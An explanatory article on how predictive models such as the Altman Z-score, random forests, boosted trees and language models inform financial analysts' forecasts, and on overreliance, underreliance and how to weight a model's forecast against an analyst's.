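# Predictive models in financial analysis: how they help analysts decide, and the problem of overreliance

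## Financial analysts, predictive models and the meaning of overreliance

A predictive model is a procedure fitted to past data that estimates something unknown, such as a company's earnings next year or the chance that a borrower defaults. Banks, fund managers and audit firms give these estimates to their staff, who then decide what to do. Some of the estimates are wrong, and nothing on the screen identifies them. Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, or giving it more weight than its accuracy warrants.

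In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an analyst at a brokerage covers a maker of industrial pumps. Her own spreadsheet puts next year's earnings at $2.40 a share, while a model her firm pays for puts them at $2.10. She has to publish one number under her own name before the market opens. A factory visit left her with the impression that a new production line will be running by spring, and the model has no input for that. It does use inventory data from thousands of other manufacturers, and unsold pumps have been piling up for two quarters, which in the past has usually come before a bad year. She saw the inventories too but gave them little weight. She could defend either estimate or a number in between, and she can't find out which is right until the company reports its earnings.

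### What each profession decides

Sell-side analysts work at brokerages or banks and publish earnings forecasts and stock recommendations for investors. *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry* (Christ, Kim and Yip, 2025) describes a job that goes well beyond forecasting. These analysts build financial models from company filings and from data they collect from customers, suppliers and competitors, and they also maintain relationships with company managers and large investors. Much of what they learn that way is soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to put into a dataset, such as an impression from a factory visit. Grennan and Michaely (2021) found that work drawing on analysts' soft information helps improve the consensus forecast, the mean or median of all analysts' current forecasts for one company.

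Fund analysts, credit officers and auditors face the same kind of choice with a different quantity on the screen.

| Professional | What she decides | What a model predicts for her | When she learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell-side analyst | Which forecast and which recommendation to publish | Earnings | When the company reports, often within months |
| Fund analyst | Whether the fund should buy, hold or sell | Returns | Over months or years, with a lot of noise |
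| Credit officer | Whether to lend, how much and at what rate | Probability of default | Over the life of the loan, and never for an applicant she turned away |
| Auditor | Whether to accept the value a company puts on an asset | Fair value, roughly the price the asset would fetch in an orderly sale | When the company sells the asset, if it ever does |

The right-hand column matters more than it may seem. A sell-side analyst can learn which models to trust because she sees her forecast error, the difference between the forecast and the actual result, several times a year, while an auditor may never get that feedback.

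### Prediction, judgement and who decides

A prediction is an estimate of an unknown quantity. Judgement, in the narrow sense, means choosing what to do given the estimate. It depends on things the estimate leaves out, above all how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Suppose a model estimates that an applicant has a 4 per cent probability of defaulting on a £100,000 loan, and the bank expects to lose £60,000 if he defaults. If the bank earns £3,000 when he repays, the loan is worth making, because the expected gain is 0.96 × £3,000 − 0.04 × £60,000 = £480. If competition reduces those earnings to £2,000, the bank should refuse the loan, because the same calculation gives an expected loss of £480, even though the predicted probability of default is still 4 per cent. A credit officer who reads "4 per cent" as "approve" is therefore using the model for a decision it was not built for.

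For the pump analyst the line is less clear, because what she publishes is itself a prediction. She uses professional judgement, in the everyday sense, both to arrive at $2.40 and to decide whether $2.40 makes the stock worth buying. She also has to answer for the result. Banks are liable for the research they publish, and eFinancialCareers' *How is AI changing careers in financial research?* concludes from this that a human must sign off each note and will want to verify it first. It is optimistic to expect verification, because people sign things they have not checked. The same article mentions AIBNKO, a company that says it produces and distributes equity research with no human intervention, so even the sign-off is perhaps less certain than the article concludes.

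How accurate a model is and whether it advises or decides are separate questions. An advisory model makes a recommendation that a person can override, while a model that decides takes the final step itself, within limits the firm has set. In 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the two main British financial regulators, asked firms in detail about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of the 105 firms that completed the full survey used agents for decision support and 46 per cent had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules. Only 2 per cent had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement, and no more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive steps such as executing trades or initiating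 payments. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says that the large investment houses JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater likewise do not let AI decide trades by itself.

These figures are only partly reassuring. A credit officer who approves whatever the model recommends, forty files a day, has in practice handed over the decision, but her firm will still report that it uses the model for decision support. Overreliance is a problem of advisory systems in particular, because it can occur only where someone is supposed to check the model's recommendations.

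### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Underreliance, the opposite mistake, means rejecting a model's output when it is right or giving it less weight than its accuracy warrants. Appropriate reliance lies between the two. Ideally, an analyst would follow the model whenever it is right and depart from it whenever it is wrong, but nobody can do this reliably without knowing the answer in advance. In practice, appropriate reliance means weighting the model's output according to its accuracy in similar cases.

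For a numerical forecast, that weight can be calculated exactly under simple assumptions. Suppose the analyst's errors on companies like this one are typically about 20 cents and the model's about 10 cents, neither forecast is systematically high or low, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. The combination with the smallest expected squared error weights each forecast in proportion to one over the square of its typical error. The model then gets 80 per cent of the weight and the analyst 20 per cent, so the analyst should publish 0.8 × $2.10 + 0.2 × $2.40, or $2.16. Publishing the model's $2.10 would be mild overreliance, and publishing $2.35 would be serious underreliance.

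The doubtful assumption is that their errors are unrelated, since the analyst and the model draw on many of the same filings. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the same calculation gives the model all of the weight. She should then publish $2.10, and doing so is not overreliance. Her own estimate deserves weight when it reflects information the model lacks, so the factory visit is more useful to her here than another careful reading of the accounts.

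A forecast can meet one part of the definition of overreliance without meeting the other. If the analyst publishes $2.16 and the company earns $2.45, she moved towards a wrong number but gave the model no more weight than it deserved. Counting the wrong outputs that people accept is a sensible measure in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answers and plants the wrong ones. On a trading floor, a single bad outcome proves very little, so one has to look at a long run of forecasts.

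For the same reason, frequent agreement with an accurate model is not necessarily overreliance. Suppose a credit model correctly recommends approving or declining 90 of 100 applications, and an officer working alone gets 85 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree on about 78 applications before she sees the model's output. If she then follows the model every time, she gets 90 right, 5 more than she would alone. Now suppose her manager worries about rubber-stamping, so she overrides 20 recommendations, picked more or less at random, to show independence. She can expect to correct 2 wrong recommendations and reverse 18 right ones, which leaves her with 74 right decisions. When wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally costly, overriding improves her results only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks. A high rate of agreement is only a reason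 to look at which outputs she accepted.

Heavy use is also a poor proxy for overreliance, because an analyst can use a tool all day and check everything it produces, or use it once a quarter and copy the answer. The preprint *Too Much of a Good Thing?* describes an inverted U in which moderate use of AI goes with more accurate analyst forecasts, and the benefit shrinks when use becomes excessive. But its abstract treats "usage" and "reliance" as the same thing.

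Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies in people that can lead to overreliance and underreliance respectively, but both outcomes can have other causes. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and to discount contrary information or fail to seek it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice more when it comes from a machine than when the same advice comes from a person. Even a sceptical buyer can overrely on a model if the vendor overstates its accuracy, and an analyst who ignores a model because she trusts only her own numbers is underrelying on it without any special aversion to machines.

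### Errors of commission and errors of omission

An error of commission is following wrong advice. Suppose a model estimates that a restaurant owner has a 2 per cent chance of default, based on three good years of accounts. The bank statements in the file show that he has been paying his suppliers later each month since spring. The credit officer sees the 2 per cent, skims the statements and approves the loan, even though she has the contrary evidence in front of her.

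An error of omission is missing something because the model did not flag it. Suppose an auditor uses a model that compares a property company's valuations with market data and lists the ones that look out of line. The list does not include an office block whose main tenant gave notice in December, which the market data do not reflect. The auditor assumes the valuation is sound because the block is not on the list, so she never opens the file.

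Omissions are probably the harder of the two to catch afterwards, because a firm can pull up every recommendation its staff accepted but has no such record of the problems nobody looked at. The opportunities for omissions also seem to be growing. In a survey of institutional investors covered by Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026), 46 per cent said they were more likely to skip companies' earnings calls and read AI-generated summaries instead, and 4 in 10 trusted AI summaries of financial content as much as those written by the sell-side. An investor who heard the call might notice a finance director dodging a question about inventories, but someone who read a summary that left out the exchange would have no reason to look for it.

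### How common the tools are in 2026

Most financial firms now use AI of some kind. In the British regulators' 2026 survey, 86 per cent of 196 responding firms did. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the share at 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022, though the regulators warn that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions have changed. Worldwide, 81 per cent of the 352 financial firms covered by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) were adopting AI at some level.

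"AI" in these surveys covers both models that predict credit defaults and chatbots that draft emails, so the headline shares only roughly show how many professionals use forecasts to make decisions. Some narrower figures give a better indication. In the Cambridge survey, 54 per cent of firms were at the pilot stage or beyond with AI for credit risk modelling. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI, but few let it call the shots* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of the 131 asset managers that the consultancy Mercer surveyed in early 2026 had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy. AI was used for insight and analysis by 68 per cent, and for autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions on recommendations or trades by 5 per cent. Only 8 per cent reported better returns.

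Firm-level figures overstate how much individual analysts use AI, because a firm counts as a user as soon as one team runs one tool. Christ and colleagues surveyed 190 sell-side analysts at 140 investment firms. Of these, 58 per cent used AI at least "a little", and the average answer was 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). The most common use was summarising text, reported by 56 analysts. Fewer than 3 per cent said that AI served primarily to develop independent forecasts, and only one of the dozen or more analysts who gave follow-up interviews mentioned using it to forecast company earnings. More than half of the 190 analysts (105, or 55 per cent) named concerns about accuracy or bias as an obstacle. When asked about benefits, 63 named a lighter workload or cheaper analysis, and 17 (9 per cent) named more accurate estimates or forecasts.

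*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) cites the survey as showing that 58 per cent of analysts "remain reluctant to adopt GenAI", meaning generative AI, the kind that writes text. According to the surveyors, who write about AI in general, 58 per cent do use AI and 42 per cent do not use it at all. Both statements could be true, since a person can use a tool a little and reluctantly, but it seems more likely that someone reversed the figure. The 9 per cent figure counts analysts who picked accuracy as a benefit of AI, so it does not measure whether anyone's forecasts improved. Analysts who do not use AI are also unlikely to have picked it. If all 17 who did were among the roughly 110 users, the share among users is about 15 per cent.

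The survey's working paper also dates from 2024, and both the tools and analysts' habits have changed since. Xue and colleagues' own evidence of how quickly such changes happen comes from 46,853 observations of US analysts' reports between January 2022 and October 2024. In December 2023 FactSet, a financial data platform, added an assistant built on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can read, summarise and write documents. The share of reports citing FactSet then rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. A citation shows that the analyst used the platform, but not necessarily the assistant.

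Whether the analysts of 2024 relied too little on their tools depends on how accurate the tools were at the tasks the analysts kept for themselves, which no survey of opinions can measure. Several of those interviewed had seen AI tools summarise information incorrectly, so for them a low score on the five-point scale may have been about right.

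## How a predictive model turns financial data into a forecast

To produce the $2.10 forecast on the pump analyst's screen, the vendor had to choose what to predict, collect data on thousands of companies, and fit a model that relates those data to the earnings the companies later reported. Before selling the forecast, the vendor should also have tested the model on data not used to build it, which is called an out-of-sample test. A short bankruptcy formula requires the same steps as a model with thousands of inputs.

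### The target and the inputs

Analysts have to define even a familiar target such as earnings. American companies report earnings per share under the official accounting rules (GAAP), and many also publish an adjusted figure that leaves out items such as restructuring costs. A model that predicts one figure will look inaccurate if it is checked against the other. For this reason, *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model's GAAP forecasts with those of analysts and tests adjusted earnings separately. It also matters whether the model predicts the level of earnings or the change from last year. If the pump maker earned $2.30 a share last year, a model that repeats that figure will usually be fairly close, but it will never predict a fall.

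A model's inputs must be limited to information that was available on the forecast date. A company whose financial year ends on 31 December may not publish its accounts until late February, so a historical test that uses those accounts for a January forecast relies on information outsiders did not have, which is a form of look-ahead bias. Frank, Gao and Yang (2023), in *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, guard against this bias by training each year's model only on examples whose outcomes were public by the end of the previous year.

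Government statistics cause a similar problem because agencies revise them. *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023), a study of earnings forecasts, takes economic growth and unemployment from a dataset that preserves the figures as they stood at each date. It also corrects for share splits. If an analyst forecasts earnings of $4 a share and the company then splits each share in two, reported earnings of $2 a share mean the forecast was exactly right, but uncorrected data would show a $2 miss.

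### A weighted sum: the Z-score

The simplest kind of model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The best-known example in finance is the Z-score, which the economist Edward Altman published in 1968 to predict corporate bankruptcy. Altman (2000), in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies*, describes how he built it. He took 33 American manufacturers that had filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965 and paired them with 33 survivors from the same industries and of similar size. From 22 candidate ratios he kept the five that worked best together. A statistical method called discriminant analysis then set the weights so that the average scores of the two groups lay as far apart as possible, relative to the spread within each group. In its more convenient form, the formula is

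Z = 1.2X₁ + 1.4X₂ + 3.3X₃ + 0.6X₄ + 1.0X₅

The example in the table is an invented company.

| Ratio | What it captures | Example value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁: working capital ÷ total assets | Short-term financial cushion | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| X₂: retained earnings ÷ total assets | Profits kept over the company's whole life | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| X₃: earnings before interest and taxes ÷ total assets | Earning power of the assets | 0.08 | 0.26 |
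| X₄: market value of shares ÷ total liabilities | How far assets can fall before debts exceed them | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| X₅: sales ÷ total assets | Sales generated by the assets | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Z | | | 3.06 |

A score below 1.81 signals distress. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Bubble Valuations and Their Impact on the Z-Score Model* puts the upper end of the grey zone at 2.99, so this company is just inside the safe range. For a single dividing line, Altman used 2.675 (often rounded to 2.67), which gave the fewest errors in his original tests. By 2000 he was recommending 1.81 as more realistic. If the company's share price halves, X₄ falls to 1.00 and Z to 2.46, which is in the grey zone, even though the accounts haven't changed. The fall may be an early warning, or it may reflect general pessimism in the stock market. In 1999, when share prices were soaring, the average score of American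 industrial firms reached almost 10, up from between 4 and 5 in earlier decades.

With accounts from the last year before bankruptcy, the five-input formula correctly classified 31 of the 33 failed firms and 32 of the 33 survivors. This test favoured the formula, because Altman had chosen the weights to separate those same firms. Later samples give a better measure of its accuracy. With the 2.67 cutoff, the score correctly identified 82 per cent of 86 distressed companies from 1969 to 1975, 85 per cent of 110 from 1976 to 1995, and 94 per cent of 120 from 1997 to 1999. Two years ahead, it identified between 68 and 75 per cent.

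The formula also raises many false alarms. Altman reports that by the 1990s some 15 to 20 per cent of all listed manufacturers scored below 1.81, and most of them did not fail. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies will fail within a year. If the score catches 84 per cent of them, as it did at the 1.81 cutoff in the late 1990s, it flags about 17. If it also flags 15 per cent of the 980 sound companies, that adds 147. Only about one in ten flagged companies then fails, so a credit officer who rejects every flagged company will turn away many sound borrowers.

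One of the five ratios, sales to assets, hardly differed between the two groups. It was 1.5 at the bankrupt firms and 1.9 at the survivors. The gap was too small for the ratio to qualify by itself, but combined with the others it contributed the second most to separating the groups. A person checking ratios one at a time would probably have dropped it. But the formula gives each ratio the same weight for every company, so an extra point of profitability adds the same amount to the score whether the company has heavy debts or none.

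### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree sorts companies into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits. Its forecast for a new company is the average past outcome of the group that company falls into. To choose each split, the software tries many inputs and cut-offs and keeps the split that most reduces the squared forecast errors.

In a small example from Van Binsbergen and colleagues, a tree first splits companies by past earnings per share, measured on a standardised scale, at a cut-off of 0.051. The 57 per cent of companies below the cut-off went on to average earnings of 0.06, and the 43 per cent above it averaged 0.73. The next split divides the low earners by past earnings again, but the high earners by share price. At this stage, share price affects the forecast only for companies whose past earnings were above the cut-off, whereas a plain weighted sum would give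 share price the same weight for every company.

If the splitting goes on long enough, each company ends up in its own group, and the tree reproduces the past perfectly but forecasts badly. A random forest reduces this problem, known as overfitting, by averaging the forecasts of many trees. The software fits each tree to a random sample of the data and considers only a random subset of the inputs at each split, so the trees make different errors, some of which cancel. The forest that van Binsbergen and colleagues use has 2,000 trees, each fitted to 1 per cent of the data and at most seven splits deep. The pump analyst gains from combining two forecasts for the same reason.

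### Boosting, worked by hand

A boosted-tree model also combines trees, but the software builds them in sequence, and each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose, for example, that four firms' earnings per share changed by 3, 1, −1 and −3 dollars.

The model starts by forecasting the mean change, 0, for every firm, so its errors equal the changes themselves. The first tree splits the firms once, by accruals, the part of reported earnings that the company has not yet received in cash. Firms A and B have low accruals and an average change of 2, while C and D have high accruals and an average change of −2. The model multiplies these averages by a learning rate, here 0.5, and adds the results to its forecasts. The forecasts become 1, 1, −1 and −1, which leaves errors, or residuals, of 2, 0, 0 and −2.

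| Firm | Actual change | Forecast after tree 1 | Residual | Forecast after tree 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.33 | 0.33 |
| D | −3 | −1 | −2 | −1.33 | −1.67 |

The next tree predicts the residuals rather than the original changes. Repeating the accruals split in the same place would help a little, but a split that isolates A or D reduces the squared errors more. Suppose A is the only firm whose inventories are shrinking. A split on inventories then gives A a value of 2 and the other three firms their average residual, −0.67. The model multiplies these values by 0.5, so it adds 1 to A's forecast and subtracts 0.33 from each of the others.

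The forecasts for B and C are now slightly less accurate than before, but the total squared error has fallen from 20 at the start to 8 after one tree and 4 after two. The third tree would adjust the forecast for D, which has the largest remaining error. A learning rate of 1 would reduce the errors faster, but the model would also fit every chance feature of these four firms. A lower rate lets later trees correct a misleading split.

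For annual earnings, Frank and colleagues use 50 trees, a learning rate of 0.1 and trees two levels deep, and they refit the model every year on the previous five years of data. Boosted trees suit financial data well. As *Real Time ML* (2024) points out, they cope with missing values, outliers and irrelevant inputs, which is useful in a study with more than 18,000 candidate signals. The same paper describes them as easy to interpret, but Frank and colleagues note that a collection of trees has no simple picture of how each input affects the result. Their view seems closer to what an analyst would experience, because she would find it much harder to trace a forecast through the sum of 50 trees than through one small tree.

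### How accurate is accurate?

A common measure of error is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Taking the root converts the result back to dollars. After the first tree, the errors of the four firms are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the mean of the squares is 2 and its root is about $1.41. Because of the squaring, one error of $2 counts as much as four errors of $1, and a few companies with extreme results can dominate the figure.

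R-squared compares the model with a simple benchmark:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of the benchmark's squared errors)

If the benchmark is the mean change of 0, its squared errors total 20 and the first tree's total 8, so R² is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. That figure is very little evidence that the tree forecasts well, because the tree was fitted to the same four firms. An out-of-sample R² applies the formula to cases held back from the fitting. It can be negative, which means the benchmark forecast those cases better than the model did.

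Tested this way on American companies from 1986 to 2019, the random forest was slightly more accurate than analysts at every forecast horizon. The next table converts van Binsbergen and colleagues' mean squared errors into dollars per share.

| Horizon | Analysts' average over-optimism | Analysts' root mean squared error | Random forest's root mean squared error | Reduction in mean squared error |
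|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $0.03 | $0.28 | $0.28 | 6% |
| Three quarters | $0.07 | $0.36 | $0.35 | 8% |
| One year | $0.15 | $0.83 | $0.82 | 2% |
| Two years | $0.38 | $1.42 | $1.38 | 6% |

At one year the improvement is about a cent a share, and much of it could come from removing the analysts' optimism. Subtracting a flat 15.4 cents from every one-year analyst forecast would have cut the analysts' mean squared error from 0.686 to 0.686 − 0.154², or about 0.662, slightly below the forest's 0.670. This comparison is unfair to the forest, which had to estimate its corrections from past data, because nobody could have known the right deduction in advance. Still, a vendor who advertises a model as "more accurate than analysts" may be selling little more than a correction for optimism. At horizons of up to three quarters, a flat deduction would not have matched the forest, so there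 the model must have been correcting for something else as well.

Stock returns are much harder to predict. In the standard reference, *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), Gu, Kelly and Xiu forecast monthly returns for nearly 30,000 American stocks using more than 900 inputs and tested the models on the years 1987 to 2016. Their best neural network, a model made of layers of simple calculations whose weights the software adjusts to fit the data, reached an out-of-sample R² of 0.40 per cent, compared with about 0.33 per cent for boosted trees and random forests. An ordinary linear regression with all the inputs scored −3.46 per cent, which means its forecasts were less accurate than predicting a zero return every month.

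An R² of 0.4 per cent is nearly useless for a single stock, but it can help a fund that chooses among many. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between forecast and outcome. Under simple assumptions, a stock with an above-average forecast beats the average about 52 times in 100. If a fund can choose among 3,000 stocks whose monthly returns typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, the 300 with the highest forecasts should beat the average by about 1.1 points a month. If the forecast errors for individual stocks were unrelated, luck would typically move the average return of 300 stocks by only about 0.6 points. But the errors are related, and trading costs money, so the true advantage is smaller.

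The benefit of using forecasts was large in Gu, Kelly and Xiu's historical test. A strategy that used neural-network forecasts to move in and out of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, had a Sharpe ratio (the average return above cash divided by the volatility of that return) of 0.77, against 0.51 for simply holding the index. A fund analyst who looks at one forecast for one stock gets almost none of this benefit, so that forecast should hardly change her mind, even if the model has made the firm a good deal of money.

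Earnings and defaults are more predictable than stock returns because competition among investors does not remove the pattern. When investors learn that a pump maker is heading for a bad year, they sell until the price reflects the news, which leaves little of the fall for anyone else to predict, but the company still has the bad year. Companies that were profitable last year tend to be profitable this year, and companies with heavy debts and little capacity to absorb losses keep failing at higher rates, however widely Altman's findings are known. An R² for stock returns is therefore not comparable with an R² for the level of earnings, where repeating last year's number would give a respectable score.

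### What the models find that analysts miss

Inventories in the pump analyst's case are part of a typical interaction, in which the meaning of one input depends on another. Unsold pumps are a bad sign when orders are falling, but may be a good one when the company is stocking up for a large contract. Analysts know this about companies they follow closely. They have a harder time working out what has followed such a combination across thousands of manufacturers, which tree models do routinely.

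The relationship between a predictor and the outcome can also be nonlinear. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that actual earnings do not rise in a straight line with past earnings, or even with analysts' forecasts. Linear models therefore made substantial errors and were less accurate than the analysts. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap for year-end share prices, where a combination of machine-learning models beat 53.7 per cent of analysts' forecasts and a linear regression beat only 19.3 per cent.

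Other patterns are too weak to notice individually. In the random forest, analysts' forecasts account for about 20 per cent of the inputs' total importance, measured by how much the splits on each input reduce squared error. Past earnings account for 15 per cent and the share price for 10. The remaining 55 per cent is spread over about 70 other inputs, few of which an analyst would find worth studying individually.

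The model's largest single input is the analysts' own forecasts. These remain useful even when the model also has 67 financial ratios, which suggests that analysts know things the public data leave out. Their errors are also partly predictable, and the model can correct the predictable part. To test whether the corrections differed usefully from company to company, van Binsbergen and colleagues sorted stocks into five groups by the gap between the analysts' forecasts and the model's, averaged over horizons and measured relative to the share price. The stocks with the least optimistic analysts returned 1.32 per cent a month on average, and those with the most optimistic lost 0.14 per cent. Deducting the same amount for optimism from every forecast could not have produced that ranking. However, the one-quarter and one-year gaps did not significantly predict returns by themselves, so the evidence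 is weaker at the horizons analysts work on most.

If the pump analyst's firm built its model the same way, the model's $2.10 forecast already incorporates the consensus, which may include her own $2.40 estimate. She should not treat the model's forecast as an independent second opinion.

In a 2025 revision of their study, which covers 1994 to 2018, Frank and colleagues found that boosted trees improved on analysts' accuracy by about as much as van Binsbergen's random forest had. The trees' forecasts also overreacted to news, though less than the analysts' did. The researchers attribute the trees' overreaction mainly to biases in the training data.

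### Language models that read filings and calls

None of these models can process text. A large language model can, and the cautious way to use one is to turn text into inputs for an ordinary model. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) describes a system called GPT-InvestAR, which puts 27 fixed questions about each company's annual report to a language model. The answers are confidence scores from 0 to 100, which a linear regression uses to rank stocks. The regression is a weighted sum much like Altman's, and an analyst can check which questions most affected the ranking. Another system in the review combines the audio and transcripts of earnings calls to predict how much a share price will move in the short term.

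The bolder approach is to ask the language model for the forecast itself. A language model generates text piece by piece, each a likely continuation of what came before, and it produces "$2.10" the same way as any other phrase. Unless a developer has trained it further for forecasting, it has not been fitted to minimise forecast errors, as a boosted model is. *ECC Analyzer* (2024) reports a test of forecasting share-price volatility after earnings calls, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, asked directly for numbers, had a mean squared error of 2.198, against 0.713 for a classical statistical method. The published figures for GPT-4 Turbo are inconsistent, since its errors at the four horizons tested average about 7.0, not 2.198, but both figures are far worse than the classical method's.

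*Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) reports a much more favourable result. They gave GPT-4 Turbo balance sheets and income statements without company names or dates and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. A simple request produced about 52 per cent correct answers, according to InvestmentNews' *Yes, AI is going to take your job* (2024). When they instructed the model to work through trends and ratios step by step, as an analyst would, it got 60.35 per cent right. Analysts' median forecast in the month after the statements came out was right 52.71 per cent of the time. The model also did about as well as neural networks trained specifically for the task. Because GPT-4 Turbo's training text also covers the period of the data, 1968 to 2021, the researchers hid the names and dates and added a test on 2022 and 2023.

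Li and colleagues, whose latest draft dates from October 2025, got worse results with the same model. They used 7,114 earnings releases from 1,000 randomly chosen companies. Half the period studied came before GPT-4 Turbo's training data end in April 2023, and half came after. The model received the text of each release and ten financial statements, and had to pick three informative sentences and three useful metrics before forecasting earnings for the year ahead. Its accuracy was closer to that of analysts when it picked the metrics they emphasise, and lower than theirs when it did not. The main findings did not change when the researchers used more elaborate instructions based on the curriculum for chartered financial analysts, or when they switched to the newer GPT-4o.

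Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev counted how often the model correctly predicted the direction of earnings, while Li and colleagues' main tests measured how far its forecasts were from the reported figure. The studies also differ in the years and companies they cover and in the material given to the model, so neither result is a reliable measure of GPT's accuracy in general, let alone that of all language models. But Li and colleagues' design is closer to how an investor uses a chatbot on the evening of an earnings release, so their result deserves more weight for that use.

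An increase of one standard deviation in how well the metrics matched was associated with a 16.8 per cent lower forecast error. The model also did better on companies that many analysts already follow, where investors need it least. Li and colleagues also asked the model for a confidence score, which gave some indication of the quality of its reasoning. But the score did not systematically fall for releases after April 2023, even though the forecasts got worse.

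OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o before 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so these results are weak evidence about the models that firms were buying at the end of 2026. To learn how well a current model forecasts earnings, a firm would have to test it on releases published after the model's training data end, then wait a year to compare the forecasts with actual earnings.

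## What analysts gain from working with a model

Once a firm knows how large a model's errors usually are, it can work out how much adding an analyst's forecast would improve on the model's alone. The economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger showed how to do this in 1969 for two forecasts that are neither too high nor too low on average. The improvement depends on how accurate each forecast is and how closely their errors move together. A fairly inaccurate analyst can therefore be more useful to a firm with a good model than a fairly accurate one.

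### Weighting two forecasts

Call the model's typical error σ₁, the analyst's σ₂ and the correlation between their errors ρ. The firm gives the model's forecast a weight of w and the analyst's a weight of 1 − w. The expected squared error of the combined forecast, or its variance, is then

variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

The firm's gain depends on the last term. If the errors are unrelated, the term is zero: one forecast is often too high when the other is too low, and the mistakes partly cancel. The more the errors move together, the less they cancel. SMU's *Combination of Forecasts*, teaching notes from Southern Methodist University in Texas, uses the example of a statistical model and a company's regional sales managers. The notes find the best weight by differentiating the variance with respect to w and setting the result to zero:

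w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Putting this weight back into the first formula gives the smallest variance the firm can reach:

variance = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose a model's earnings forecasts typically miss by 4 cents a share and an analyst's by 5 cents, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. The covariance of the errors is 0.5 × 4 × 5, or 10, so the combined forecast has the smallest error variance when the model's weight is (25 − 10) ÷ (16 + 25 − 20), or 0.71. That variance is 16 × 25 × 0.75 ÷ 21, or 14.3. The analyst is less accurate than the model and shares many of its mistakes, yet giving her forecast the other 29 per cent of the weight reduces the typical error from 4 cents to 3.78, the square root of 14.3.

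| Correlation between errors | Weight on the model | Weight on the analyst | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 3.12 cents |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 3.48 cents |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 3.78 cents |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.00 cents |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | −0.40 | 3.90 cents |

At a correlation of 0.8, the analyst's weight falls to zero. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues give the general rule in *The forecast combination puzzle*. Both weights stay above zero only while the correlation is below the smaller error divided by the larger, which here is 4 ÷ 5. The pump analyst's errors were twice the model's, so her limit was 0.5, and her estimate got no weight at that correlation. Above the limit her weight turns negative, so the firm's best forecast would be on the opposite side of the model's forecast from hers. Few managers would publish such a number, and they would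 be right to hesitate, because it is reliable only if their estimate of the correlation is.

The table also suggests that an analyst can help the firm about as much by finding information the model lacks as by becoming a fifth more accurate. If she reduced her typical error from 5 cents to 4 and the correlation stayed at 0.5, the combined error would fall to 3.46 cents. If her typical error stayed at 5 cents but the new information halved the correlation to 0.25, the combined error would fall to 3.48 cents.

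An analyst who replaces her own forecast with the model's reduces her typical error from 5 cents to 4. But the error in her firm's combined forecast rises from 3.78 cents back to 4, because averaging the model's forecast with a copy of itself changes nothing. A firm that pays analysts for individual accuracy therefore gives them a reason to copy the model, which deprives the firm of a second opinion.

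Moving part of the way towards the model is less wasteful, but it can still do harm if the firm doesn't know about it. If she moves halfway and the firm then gives her adjusted forecast the 29 per cent weight that was right for her original one, her own estimate has a weight of only 14 per cent. The combined error is then 3.84 cents, and about a quarter of the gain is lost. Either she or the firm should combine the two forecasts, but not both.

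### Why a plain average is hard to beat

The firm has to estimate the true errors and their correlation from past forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues show that uncertainty in the estimated weight adds to the combined forecast's error. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, the added variance equals the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts.

In the 4-cent and 5-cent example, a plain average has a typical error of 3.91 cents, which is worse than the 3.78 cents from the ideal weighting but better than the model alone. An estimated weight beats the plain average only if it is typically within about 0.2 of the right value. With errors of this size, estimating the weight that closely takes roughly 15 to 20 past forecasts from each forecaster, or four to five years of quarterly results. By then the vendor has probably refitted the model, and the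 analyst may have changed jobs.

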